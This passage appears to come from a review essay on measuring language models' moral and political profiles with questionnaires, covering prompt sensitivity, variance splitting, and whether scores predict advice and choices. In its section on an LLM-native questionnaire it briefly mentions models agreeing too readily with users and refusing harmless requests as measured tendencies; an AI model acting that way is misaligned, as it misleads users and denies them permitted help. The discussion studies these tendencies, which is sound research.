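Kirgis checked whether the foundations were related across models as the theory predicts. Loyalty, authority and sanctity had the strongest correlations, as expected. Care was strongly correlated with sanctity and authority, but not with fairness. Among the Norwegians, care had a correlation of 0.61 with fairness and only 0.18 with authority. The comparison is rough, because the Norwegians filled in the MFQ instead of rating vignettes. Kirgis thinks his result gives some support for using the theory with models, and he attributes the unexpected links to developers' efforts to prevent toxic output. If that explanation is correct, a model's care score partly measures how cautious its developer was, which is not what it measures in people.

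His ratings are still useful as descriptions. Most of the models rate disloyal acts as less wrong than Americans do, and people who ask them for advice may notice. But concluding that the models value loyalty less requires invariance.

### Is the standard too strict?

Much research on human values would also fail the standard of full invariance. Psychologists have used the MFQ in hundreds of studies despite its problems, and Atari and colleagues cite evidence that its scores predict people's positions on disputed political issues even after adjusting for ideology, age, gender and religious attendance. It may seem unfair to demand more from research on language models.

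Part of the answer is that those predictions concern differences between people within one group, where invariance between groups does not matter. Psychologists do relax the standard when they compare nations, for example with the 25 percent rule. But they still test for invariance and report which scales fail, as Atari and colleagues did with sanctity. Most studies that compare models report no such test.

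A more modest proposal is to rank the models and ignore their absolute scores. Didenko and colleagues found that their models kept the same ranking across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale. They tested choices between two courses of action rather than moral foundations. Even a repeatable ranking can be wrong, though. If one model always interprets two of the loyalty items in an unusual way that lowers its score, it will always rank too low. Sühr and colleagues add that on ordinary accuracy tests, rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A study of how different corpora affect moral profiles can't meet that condition, because it has to compare models trained on different data.

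A reasonable standard would depend on the size of the difference and on how it is spread over the items. An average gap of 0.3 points on a six-item scale disappears if one item is off by 1.8 points, or two items by 0.9 each, and the sanctity example shows how easily that could happen. To dismiss a two-point gap that appears on all six items, a critic would have to argue that every item had changed its meaning in the same direction and by a similar amount. Readers can judge this if researchers publish each item's score along with the average for each foundation.

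## How much the answers depend on the prompt

Suppose a model scores 3.1 for loyalty under one prompt and 2.4 under another. How much this matters depends on what the researcher changed. Replacing "opinion" with "view", reversing the numbers on the scale or running the same prompt again doesn't change the question, so the answer should stay the same. Switching to Hindi, asking the model to answer as a retired colonel or requesting an essay instead of a number creates a new situation, where a different answer may be appropriate. The fourth premise requires moral profiles to stay the same when researchers reword the question or renumber the scale, but not across every language and role.

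### Rewording and renumbering

The best-known evidence of instability comes from models that are now old. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten versions of the sentence that introduces each statement of the Political Compass Test. The versions differed in wording, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Both models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a change in their answers.

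GPT-3.5's scores ranged from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis, depending on the prompt's wording. Mistral's scores moved by a similar distance, about three points on axes 20 points long. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but their answers to individual statements were less consistent. Across wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

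The order of the answer options seems to affect the consistency of MFQ answers more than small changes of wording do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested models on the MFQ and on scales of sexism and racism. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of a sentence had little effect, and most models reached an average consistency of at least 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Reversing the order of the options made the answers much less consistent, even though the options still meant the same thing.

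Andersen and Dichas kept the Norwegian MFQ items and reversed only the numbers on the answer scale, so that 1 meant the high end. They measured each model's squared distance from the average Norwegian profile, adjusted for how much Norwegians vary. Reversing the numbers reduced this distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Two studies of the same model that each used a different numbering could therefore have reported squared distances that differed by a factor of about two.

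Andersen and Dichas dealt with this by averaging the two versions, which cancels out a fixed preference for high numbers, as it does with forward- and reverse-keyed items. They do not claim that the average is closer to the truth than either version, and it would not be if the bias changed size when the numbers were reversed. Their results changed less when they varied the word that cues the answer. The order of the foundations stayed the same in all four versions they compared.

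### Forced and free answers

In early 2024 Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of them had pressed the model to choose one of the test's four options, and some described this as a way to bring out its true views. When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the options without this pressure, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 percent said the model could not express an opinion, and 63 percent gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore makes models give answers they often would not give otherwise.

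They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. A tendency to agree in one format, or to disagree in the other, fits this pattern better than the explanation that free text let the models explain their opinions better, which would probably have produced some switches to agreement too. Two of the researchers read a sample of 200 free replies, of which 158 disagreed with the statement and 32 agreed.

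Röttger and colleagues prefer free-text answers because they are closer to how people use chatbots. That makes them a good choice for studying a chatbot's influence on its users, but they aren't automatically more accurate. The free-text prompts still required a clear stance, and small changes to them still produced contradictory answers on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

The answer format can also change the apparent effect of a corpus. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of two groups' opinions, models that answered directly favoured the larger group by more than its share of the corpus, at least on questions that the training covered. When models reasoned before answering, their preferences roughly matched the mixture. The questions came from American opinion surveys, but answers to a moral questionnaire could easily differ between the two formats in the same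 way.

### Fine-tuning on neutral text

If a political test measures political views, fine-tuning a model to summarize scientific papers should hardly affect its score. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this with small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma. For each of four tasks, including summarization and question answering, they fine-tuned every model once on politically neutral text and once on political text. They then gave each version the test with the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues and eight combinations of the settings that control how the program picks tokens. This produced 2,693 completed tests.

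The token settings had almost no effect. Wording significantly affected the scores on both axes in all four models, and so did fine-tuning, except on Falcon's economic score. Surprisingly, the content of the fine-tuning text made little difference. Counting each model, task and axis separately, neutral text shifted the score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons and political text in 24.

If a model's score shifts after fine-tuning on conservative newspapers, researchers therefore can't attribute the shift to their conservatism unless a second copy, fine-tuned on a similar amount of neutral text, shifts less or in another direction. But the counts don't rule out an effect of political content, because they ignore the size and direction of the shifts. They may also overstate how often neutral text matters. The token settings barely affected the answers, so the eight tests under each wording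 were nearly duplicates, and treating them as separate evidence makes small shifts look significant.

In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on the prompt's wording. A before-and-after comparison with one prompt may therefore give a different result from the same comparison with another. The experiment did not use a moral questionnaire, but both problems could affect one.

### Assigned characters

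Giving a model a character to play is meant to change its answers, and models can produce very different political profiles on request. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated the changes due to character from the variation between repeats of the same question. They had 15 models answer the MFQ as 100 different characters, asking each question ten times per character at a low sampling temperature.

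For each model they computed two standard deviations on the scale from 0 to 5. The standard deviation between repeats, whose inverse they call "moral robustness", ranged from 0.009 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. The standard deviation between characters, which they call "moral susceptibility", ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' individualizing scores were on average 1.9 points above their binding scores without a character, and 0.4 points below them with one of the characters.

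"Robustness" is a misleading name here, because the wording of the questions never changed. A model could score 3.00 every time on the original wording and 2.00 every time on a paraphrase, and still count as perfectly robust. The steadiest model, Sonnet 4.5, also gave unusual answers, with the lowest default care score of the 15 models (2.0, against an average of 4.1).

Costa and colleagues also suggest that post-training determines robustness and that pretraining determines susceptibility. The first suggestion has some support, since model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. The second rests on their finding no significant effect of family on susceptibility. But family still accounted for 54 percent of the variation in susceptibility, compared with the average of about 36 percent expected by chance with six families among 15 models. A sample this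 small could easily miss a real effect. The study also included no base models, which would have shown more directly what pretraining contributes.

A model whose answers don't change with the character may not be processing the prompt properly. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* gave six models the MFQ-2 under 19 national identities, with 50 answer sheets for each. Nationality made a significant difference to 34 of the 36 items for Qwen 2.5 7B but to only two for Mistral 7B, whose answers were also the furthest from those of real people. Andersen and Dichas found something similar when they told models to answer first as someone devoted to the individualizing foundations, then as someone devoted to the binding ones. On a combined measure with a maximum of 60, Gemma 4 shifted by 32.6 points, while two models that had failed the attention check shifted by less than 2.

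### The same questionnaire in another language

Translation is harder to classify. If the model has one set of values, faithfully translating a question shouldn't change the values its answer expresses. But a model learns Hindi from text by Hindi speakers, so its answers to questions in Hindi may reflect what those writers valued.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, studied 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They gave the models the MFQ in each language, using several versions of the prompt, and averaged the answers. The profiles differed by language, and Hindi stood out for its high sanctity score. Farid and colleagues treat these profiles only as a "complementary diagnostic", because direct answers to psychological questionnaires may depend on the prompt and need not reflect stable values. They also note that the published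 profiles come from an earlier set of languages and that new Arabic and Russian results are pending, so the details may change. They base their main conclusions on moral dilemmas, where the models' verdicts also varied by language. Even between English and Spanish, the language closest to English, verdicts on dilemmas translated from English differed in 18 percent of cases.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine commercial models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. Results were similar across the five runs. The models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity and lower on fairness in Chinese than in English, so the same model would look more conservative in Chinese.

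Part of this gap may come from missing answers. Across all seven questionnaires, the models gave no valid answer to 17 percent of the items in English and 9 percent in Chinese, after up to five attempts. Loyalty was among the worst scales, with 27 percent missing over both languages. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever items remained, so the English and Chinese loyalty scores may be based on different questions. They also compared two versions of the instructions, and scores changed more on the MFQ than on any other questionnaire. Because they ran the versions about two months apart, updates to the models could have caused some of that change.

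*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) appears to contradict these results. It gave ten models a questionnaire on basic values such as security and tradition in English and Chinese, found correlations between 0.954 and 0.991 between each model's two profiles, and concluded that the profiles are effectively the same in both languages. But two profiles can correlate highly even when the scores shift by an amount that matters. For example, adding half a point to each of the three binding foundations in the average default MFQ profile from Costa and colleagues (4.11, 4.41, 2.53, 2.55 and 1.95) produces a profile that has a correlation of 0.997 with the original. Yet this change reduces the difference between individualizing and binding scores by half a point, which is more than half the difference for a politically moderate American.

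### Splitting the variance

A researcher who wants to know how much of a gap between models is due to the prompt can treat each answer as a sum:

*x* = μ + *M* + *P* + *I* + *MP* + *MI* + *PI* + *e*

Here μ is the overall average, and *M*, *P* and *I* are the effects of the model, the prompt and the item. The double letters are interactions. For example, *MP* is positive when a prompt raises one model's answers more than it raises other models' answers. The remainder, *e*, is mostly sampling variation, the chance differences between runs of the same prompt. To estimate the parts, the researcher gives every item to every model under every prompt several times. If the averages for the prompts differ by more than sampling variation would produce, the excess is the prompt variance. The researcher estimates the other parts in a similar way.

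Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that the item part of an average's variance shrinks only with more items, and the prompt part only with more prompts. More repeats reduce only the sampling part. In applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the correct ones.

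Now suppose two models differ by 0.4 points on loyalty. For each model, the standard deviation of the score between prompts is 0.6, and each gets 12 prompts of its own. Leaving sampling aside, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6² / 12 + 0.6² / 12) ≈ 0.25

The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the models may not differ at all. Adding a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs of the same prompt makes it possible to compare other designs:

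| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One for each model, chosen separately | 1,000 | 0.85 |
| Twelve for each model, chosen separately | 1 | 0.27 |
| Twelve for each model, chosen separately | 100 | 0.25 |
| The same one for both models | 1,000 | 0.38 |
| The same twelve for both models | 100 | 0.11 |

As with extra answer sheets from a single training run, running one prompt a thousand times gives no information about the next prompt, so the 0.6 does not shrink. With 12 prompts, going from one run to a hundred makes little difference for the same reason.

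The last two rows assume that the prompts affect both models in much the same way, with a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between the effects. With *V* shared prompts and a standard deviation of σ between them, the standard error, again without sampling, is

σ · √(2(1 − ρ) / *V*)

When a prompt raises both scores by half a point, that half point cancels out of the difference between them. Using the same prompts for both versions gains nothing if ρ is zero, and it increases the error in the difference if ρ is negative. Röttger and colleagues' results include one case where a prompt moved two models in opposite directions and one where it moved them in the same direction. Asking how the model "perceives" a statement gave Mistral its most left-wing economic score in the reported comparison and GPT-3.5 its least left-wing one, but it made both models less libertarian on the social axis. Two versions of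 one model probably react more alike than models from different companies, but the results for Gemma and Mistral after fine-tuning show that ρ can still be well below 1.

The choice of items also limits how precisely two models can be compared. It adds no error to a claim about only the six loyalty items of the MFQ, since both models answer all six. For a claim about loyalty in general, the interaction *MI* matters, because six other items might have favoured the other model. If this interaction has a standard deviation of 0.5, using six items contributes a standard error of 0.29 to the difference between the models, and adding prompts does not reduce it. A claim about the corpora the two models were trained on must also allow for chance differences between training runs.

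Prompts are not always an important source of error. In Messing's analysis of a general-knowledge test, all the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the average, and the items accounted for most of the rest. This result may not apply to moral questionnaires, because a question about the relevance of loyalty lacks the correct answer that keeps a model's responses to a chemistry question stable. Messing recommends a small pilot study for each task. None of the studies above separates the effects of model, prompt, item and sampling on moral questionnaires in one design. Didenko and colleagues, for example, give intervals for the choice of their 225 vignettes but state that they did not vary the wording, so the stable rankings they found may not hold under other prompts.

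### No value, or a spread of answers?

One interpretation of unstable answers is that the model has no value to measure. If a model calls sex outside marriage immoral when the prompt contains "thoughts" but denies that it is immoral when the prompt contains "view", it seems wrong to attribute either opinion to it. Röttger and colleagues note that wording also somewhat affects people's answers, but they consider the instability in language models clearly more extreme.

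Alternatively, the value can be treated as a distribution over contexts. The model tends to give certain answers across many prompts, and its answer to any one prompt is a sample from that distribution. This view is reasonable because a language model's output is already a set of probabilities. Röttger and colleagues placed the models they tested between the two extremes, with stable opinions on some statements and answers closer to random on others.

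Some evidence suggests that answers vary with the prompt in systematic ways. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), prompts that took a favourable, neutral or unfavourable view of a value shifted seven models' answers in the expected order on all ten values tested, and three more models' answers on nine. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B already showed such shifts. Shao and colleagues found that models' answers also have recognizable patterns that carry over between two languages. A program trained to recognize models by their answers in one language named the right model up to 78 percent of the time in the other, compared with 11 percent by guessing.

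*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that changing the prompt usually did not change whether a value was encouraged, discouraged or neutral in a given scenario. It mainly changed how strongly the model expressed the value. The MFQ scores the strength of each answer, so the same effect there would change a model's scores.

Averaging can help even when single prompts are unreliable. Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the interaction between model and prompt has one of 0.6. With one prompt, only 20 percent of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between the models:

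0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

With 12 shared prompts, the second term is divided by 12 and the share rises to 75 percent. To test whether the models differ in some lasting way, a researcher can split the prompts at random into two halves and rank the models by each half. The two rankings should be unrelated if there are no lasting differences. If they agree, the models do differ, though possibly only in a habit of answering that all the prompts bring out.

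It is hard to decide which prompts to average over. Ten paraphrases written by one research team are not a random sample of the prompts a model could receive, and the average depends on the mix. For example, a model that agreed with a statement under 80 percent of multiple-choice prompts and 10 percent of free-text prompts would agree 45 percent of the time over equal numbers of each. If nine in ten prompts asked for free text, as is more likely in ordinary use, it would agree 17 percent of the time. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making claims about particular settings rather than about a model's values in general. For a comparison of two corpora, this means specifying the kinds of prompt in advance, giving every model the same prompts, and reporting how much the difference between models varies across kinds of prompt.

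## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

A model's moral profile may be consistent across prompts and still not predict how the model behaves. For example, a model with a high loyalty score might advise an employee to expose a colleague. The fifth premise is that scores predict conduct, which for a language model means the advice it gives, the choices it makes and the text it writes.

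Psychologists say a test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same trait, or of traits that theory connects with it, and predictive validity if its scores predict behaviour outside the test. Convergent validity would require models with high loyalty scores on the MFQ to rate disloyal acts in vignettes more severely than other models do. Predictive validity would require them to give loyalty more weight when advising users. The MFQ can easily have convergent validity without predictive validity if models have learned a consistent way of describing moral principles that has little effect on their advice.

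### Scores and advice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports the most direct test with the MFQ. The researchers first checked whether 17 models' MFQ scores correlate with their scores on the sexism and racism scales as people's do. Authority scores had a correlation of 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Fairness scores had a correlation of −0.37 with hostile sexism. The researchers count this as convergent validity. With only 17 models, though, both 95 percent intervals include zero, running from about −0.06 to 0.75 for authority and −0.72 to 0.13 for fairness.

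They then asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, between 37 and 60 for each foundation. GPT-4o judged whether each reply favoured the action that fits the foundation, and its judgements matched the researchers' 88 percent of the time. They excluded one model because it did not follow the instructions well enough. Among the other 16, the correlation between MFQ score and advice was negative or only weakly positive for each of the five foundations.

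This is bad news for the fifth premise, but the test could have missed a real connection, because the models' advice was so similar. On the 43 loyalty dilemmas, 14 of the 16 models favoured the loyal action in 32 to 40 percent of cases, a range of three or four dilemmas. Correlations shrink when respondents are alike. If a correlation is *r* in a varied group, and choosing similar respondents cuts the standard deviation of one measure to a fraction *u* of its former size, the correlation becomes

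*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If the standard deviation of questionnaire scores falls to a third of its original value, a correlation of 0.5 between scores and behavior drops to 0.19. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

The scoring of the advice is also debatable. In one loyalty dilemma, someone must decide whether to tell a manager about an underperforming colleague, and the researchers score keeping quiet as disloyal. Anyone who thinks loyalty means standing by colleagues would score it the opposite way.

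The researchers suspect that blunt questions on sensitive topics trigger guardrails that ordinary requests do not. Their results on racism fit this explanation. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire, but their recommendations of places to live favoured white users over Black users by a wider margin.

### A moral prompt and a donation

An older experiment, on models now mainly of historical interest, seemed to show that moral scores correlate with behaviour. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the MFQ to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. Most of the default profiles were closest to those of conservative people. To test consistency, they placed 50 random dialogues from books before the questionnaire. GPT-3's fairness and loyalty scores hardly varied, its care and authority scores varied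 more, and PaLM was steadier overall. This tested the effect of irrelevant context, but not of rewording the questions.

They next searched for short prompts that raised GPT-3's score on one moral foundation as far as possible above its scores on the others. With each prompt in place, they asked the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. If it agreed, they offered amounts from $10 to $250 and averaged them, weighting each amount by the probability the model gave it.

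| Prompt, paraphrased | Foundation raised most | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $92.66 |
| You dislike causing harm | Care | $88.09 |
| Rich and poor deserve equitable treatment | Fairness | $108.07 |
| You would sacrifice yourself for your country | Loyalty | $144.87 |
| You believe in traditional roles | Authority | $97.71 |
| Some people matter more than others | Sanctity | $112.45 |
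| You are politically liberal | | $95.86 |
| You are politically conservative | | $23.93 |

The model gave 39 percent less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that MFQ scores correlate with behaviour on other tasks, so a consistent bias in the scores may indicate a consistent bias in behaviour.

The table doesn't support this well. All three prompts for binding foundations raised the donation, while the conservative prompt cut it by about three quarters. The researchers acknowledge the contradiction and suggest that the conservative prompt produced a profile unlike that of real conservatives. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 responded to the wording of each prompt. For example, telling the model that it would sacrifice itself hints fairly directly that it should be generous.

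Even a more consistent result would not show that default scores predict conduct, because the prompt can change the score and the donation separately. Suppose that by default, model A scores 2.0 for loyalty and donates $100, while model B scores 3.0 and donates $60. A loyalty prompt adds one point and $40 to each. Within each model, the higher score then goes with the larger donation, but without the prompt, the model with the higher score donates less. Abdulhai and colleagues ran the donation task on only one version of GPT-3, so they could not compare default scores and donations across models.

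A prompt that changes a model's questionnaire scores does not always change its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 assistants on personality rather than morality. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but barely changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion about a moral dilemma. Without such instructions, about 24 percent of the associations between trait scores and behaviour on the tasks were statistically significant. Only 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

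That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they were relating small differences between repeated runs of the same model. Those differences may be mostly noise, and they are little evidence of whether a model that scores high behaves differently from one that scores low. The largest Qwen model was also an exception, with 82 percent of its associations in the same direction as in humans.

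### A questionnaire written for language models

The MFQ and personality inventories might fail to predict what a model does simply because they ask about human lives. Juan Manuel Contreras tests this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* with a questionnaire about things chatbots do. Contreras started from 12 tendencies that researchers have seen vary between models, such as agreeing too readily with users or refusing harmless requests. Each tendency got 20 statements, about half reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe observable habits, such as giving more background than the user asked for, and avoid words like "feel" and "enjoy".

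After analysing the answers of 25 models, Contreras kept 100 statements in five scales. The scales' internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests that invited the five kinds of conduct without demanding them. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

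| Scale | Questionnaire and human ratings | Questionnaire and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
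| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

Human and model ratings of how the 25 models behaved agreed moderately well, but questionnaire scores hardly predicted the human ratings (average 0.09, interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness is the most informative example because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost two standard deviations below average for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

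Unreliable ratings can hide a real correlation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, and by that of the questionnaire, which here is close to 1. For verbosity this gives

0.40 / √0.31 ≈ 0.72

Verbosity may therefore be a real exception, although the interval around the original 0.40 includes zero and the verbosity scores correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. After the correction, the other four scales fall between −0.18 and 0.26.

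The questionnaire also failed a test of convergent validity. Its statements and scenarios were meant to cover the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Contreras notes that about 50 models would be needed to detect a true correlation of 0.40 reliably, and that 20 requests may have drawn out too little of the behaviour. The scales describe conversational style rather than moral values. Still, the result makes it harder to blame the gap between scores and behaviour on the questionnaires' human vocabulary, and a version of the MFQ rewritten for chatbots could well have the same problem. Contreras suggests that post-training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. If so, fine-tuning could change a model's scores on a moral questionnaire a lot but its advice only a little.

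### Moral values and political answers

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that a model with strong binding values will give conservative political answers. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* tested this by telling 12 assistants that they had endorsed, or rejected, every MFQ item for one foundation, then giving them the Political Compass Test. The table shows the average position after endorsement minus the average after rejection, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or toward social authoritarianism.

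| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift | Social shift when predicting another person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −4.94 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −4.82 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | +6.64 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | +7.53 |
| Sanctity | +0.61 | +4.83 | +5.31 |

Binding values pushed the models toward conservative answers, mainly on social questions. For authority, 11 of the 12 models became more authoritarian and none became less so. The effect on economic questions was small, especially for sanctity.

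Part of the social effect is close to circular because the two questionnaires overlap. For example, the MFQ has an item on chastity, and the Political Compass Test has one on sex outside marriage. A model that has just been told it values chastity can answer the second item largely from what it was told, without needing a broader moral outlook.

The last column suggests that the models were also using their knowledge of which moral and political views usually go together. The social shifts grew when the models predicted the answers of another person with the same moral profile. They grew again, to 9.28 for authority, when the models played a political strategist choosing answers that would appeal to a voter with that profile. A model could know which views go together whatever its own default profile. To show that default profiles predict politics, researchers would need to compare models'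 unprompted MFQ scores with their unprompted positions on the compass.

The study compared models with people on two ethical theories but on none of the five foundations. People who endorsed utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total benefit, were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than people who rejected it. The models shifted in the same directions, by 2.4 and 2.0 points, so their economic shift was about three times the difference found in people.

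### Judging, predicting and deciding

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows that a model's moral answers depend on which question it gets about the same case. In each vignette, someone witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the severity of the crime and the witness's relationship to the culprit, from stranger to family member. They asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" With several wordings of each case, this came to 1,296 prompts.

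When asked what is right, every model favoured reporting the culprit in nearly all conditions, with a median rate above 0.9, and the culprit's relationship to the witness made little difference. The models predicted that real people would report far less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. For a burglary by the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting is right but that people do not do it. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what is right than to their predictions about people.

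The researchers also counted moral words in the models' explanations. Fairness words were prominent when the models judged what was right, and loyalty words were prominent when they made predictions about people. The count is rough because "theft" is classed as a fairness word and is hard to avoid when explaining a burglary.

The MFQ's questions are about what matters when judging right and wrong, so its scores probably resemble the answers about what is right. A low loyalty score would then fit the models' decisions to report friends, which mildly supports the fifth premise. But the score would be a poor guide to what the same model writes when a user asks how a sister is likely to react, or wants a realistic character for a novel. "Do you report it?" is also a question about intentions, since no model in the study had anyone to report to.

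### Alternatives to questionnaires

One alternative is to let models answer freely and code the replies. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models about governments that restrict a right, for example during a natural disaster. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5 in one format and wrote a paragraph in the other, and GPT-4.1 coded the paragraphs on the same scale. On a subset of 20 scenarios, no model's ratings differed significantly from those of four human annotators, but the free-text answers of nine of the 11 models did, mostly by endorsing restrictions more than the annotators did.

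Coding also introduces errors. When two people coded 100 of these replies, they chose the same point on the scale only 56 percent of the time, though they were within one point of each other in 95 percent of cases. Model coders can agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another, as GPT-4o did in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. But they can also share a bias with the models they rate. In the study by Contreras, the questionnaire's responsiveness scale had a correlation of 0.53 with model ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so a check against model ratings alone would have made the scale seem to work.

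Vignettes with varied features, like those about reporting crimes, avoid asking a model how much it values loyalty. The researcher can estimate the weight of loyalty from the choices:

loyalty effect = P(report a stranger) − P(report a relative)

If a model reports strangers in 80 percent of cases and relatives in 50 percent, the effect of closeness is 0.3. As with the difference between individualizing and binding scores, a constant tendency to answer "yes" cancels out, except near the limits of the scale. When a model's answers favour reporting almost everyone, as all six models' answers did when asked what is right, closeness can make little difference.

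*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. On its measure of agreement between the two, GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.653, while models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly scored below 0.25.

*Knowing But Not Doing* tested ten models on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, asking them to choose between actions that served different basic values. Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people. A strict standard would therefore disqualify the questionnaire for people too. Rewording the prompt changed the choices much less than it changed the questionnaire scores. Choice tasks still need careful design, because Meyer and colleagues found response bias in them too, such as a preference for whichever lottery is labelled "B".

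The ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* also made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, so there was almost no difference in behaviour for their questionnaire scores to predict. This lack of variation may be the main limit of the evidence so far, which comes almost entirely from assistants that developers have trained toward similar behaviour. Models trained on sharply different text could differ more in both scores and behaviour, and a correlation between the two might then appear. Testing this requires measuring both in the same set of models, using behaviour that doesn't depend on self-description. One example is the output of the hate-speech and misinformation classifiers that Feng and colleagues built on models trained on partisan text.

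## How partisan and web text shift the measured profile

The sixth premise is that differences between models' profiles come from their training text. The obvious test is to train copies of one model on text from opposite political sides and measure all the copies the same way. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words. Both models are now very old.

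### Six partisan corpora

The researchers collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, with one corpus of news articles and one of Reddit posts for each leaning. The "centrist" Reddit posts came from forums that are not about politics. After removing posts that a classifier marked as hateful, they continued pretraining each model on each corpus and scored the resulting models on the Political Compass Test.

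Feng and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support", did the same for words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and counted a difference of more than 0.3 between the two totals as a strong opinion. They had GPT-2 write a reply to the statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with it. Three people read 110 model replies and found a clear stance in only 80. The classifying model was right about 97 percent of those 80.

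Left-leaning text generally moved the models toward the economic left and toward libertarian social views, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 with Reddit text and 0.64 with news text, while its economic score changed by 0.61 with Reddit text and 0.90 with news text.

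The average of 1.60 across three Reddit corpora is hard to reconcile with a shift of 6.00 on one of them, which alone would make the average size at least 2.0. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out, in which case the average understates how far the models moved. Rewording the prompt moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral by about three points on the same test, so a shift of less than a point is weak evidence that a model learned anything from a newspaper, though a shift of six points is much harder to attribute to prompt wording.

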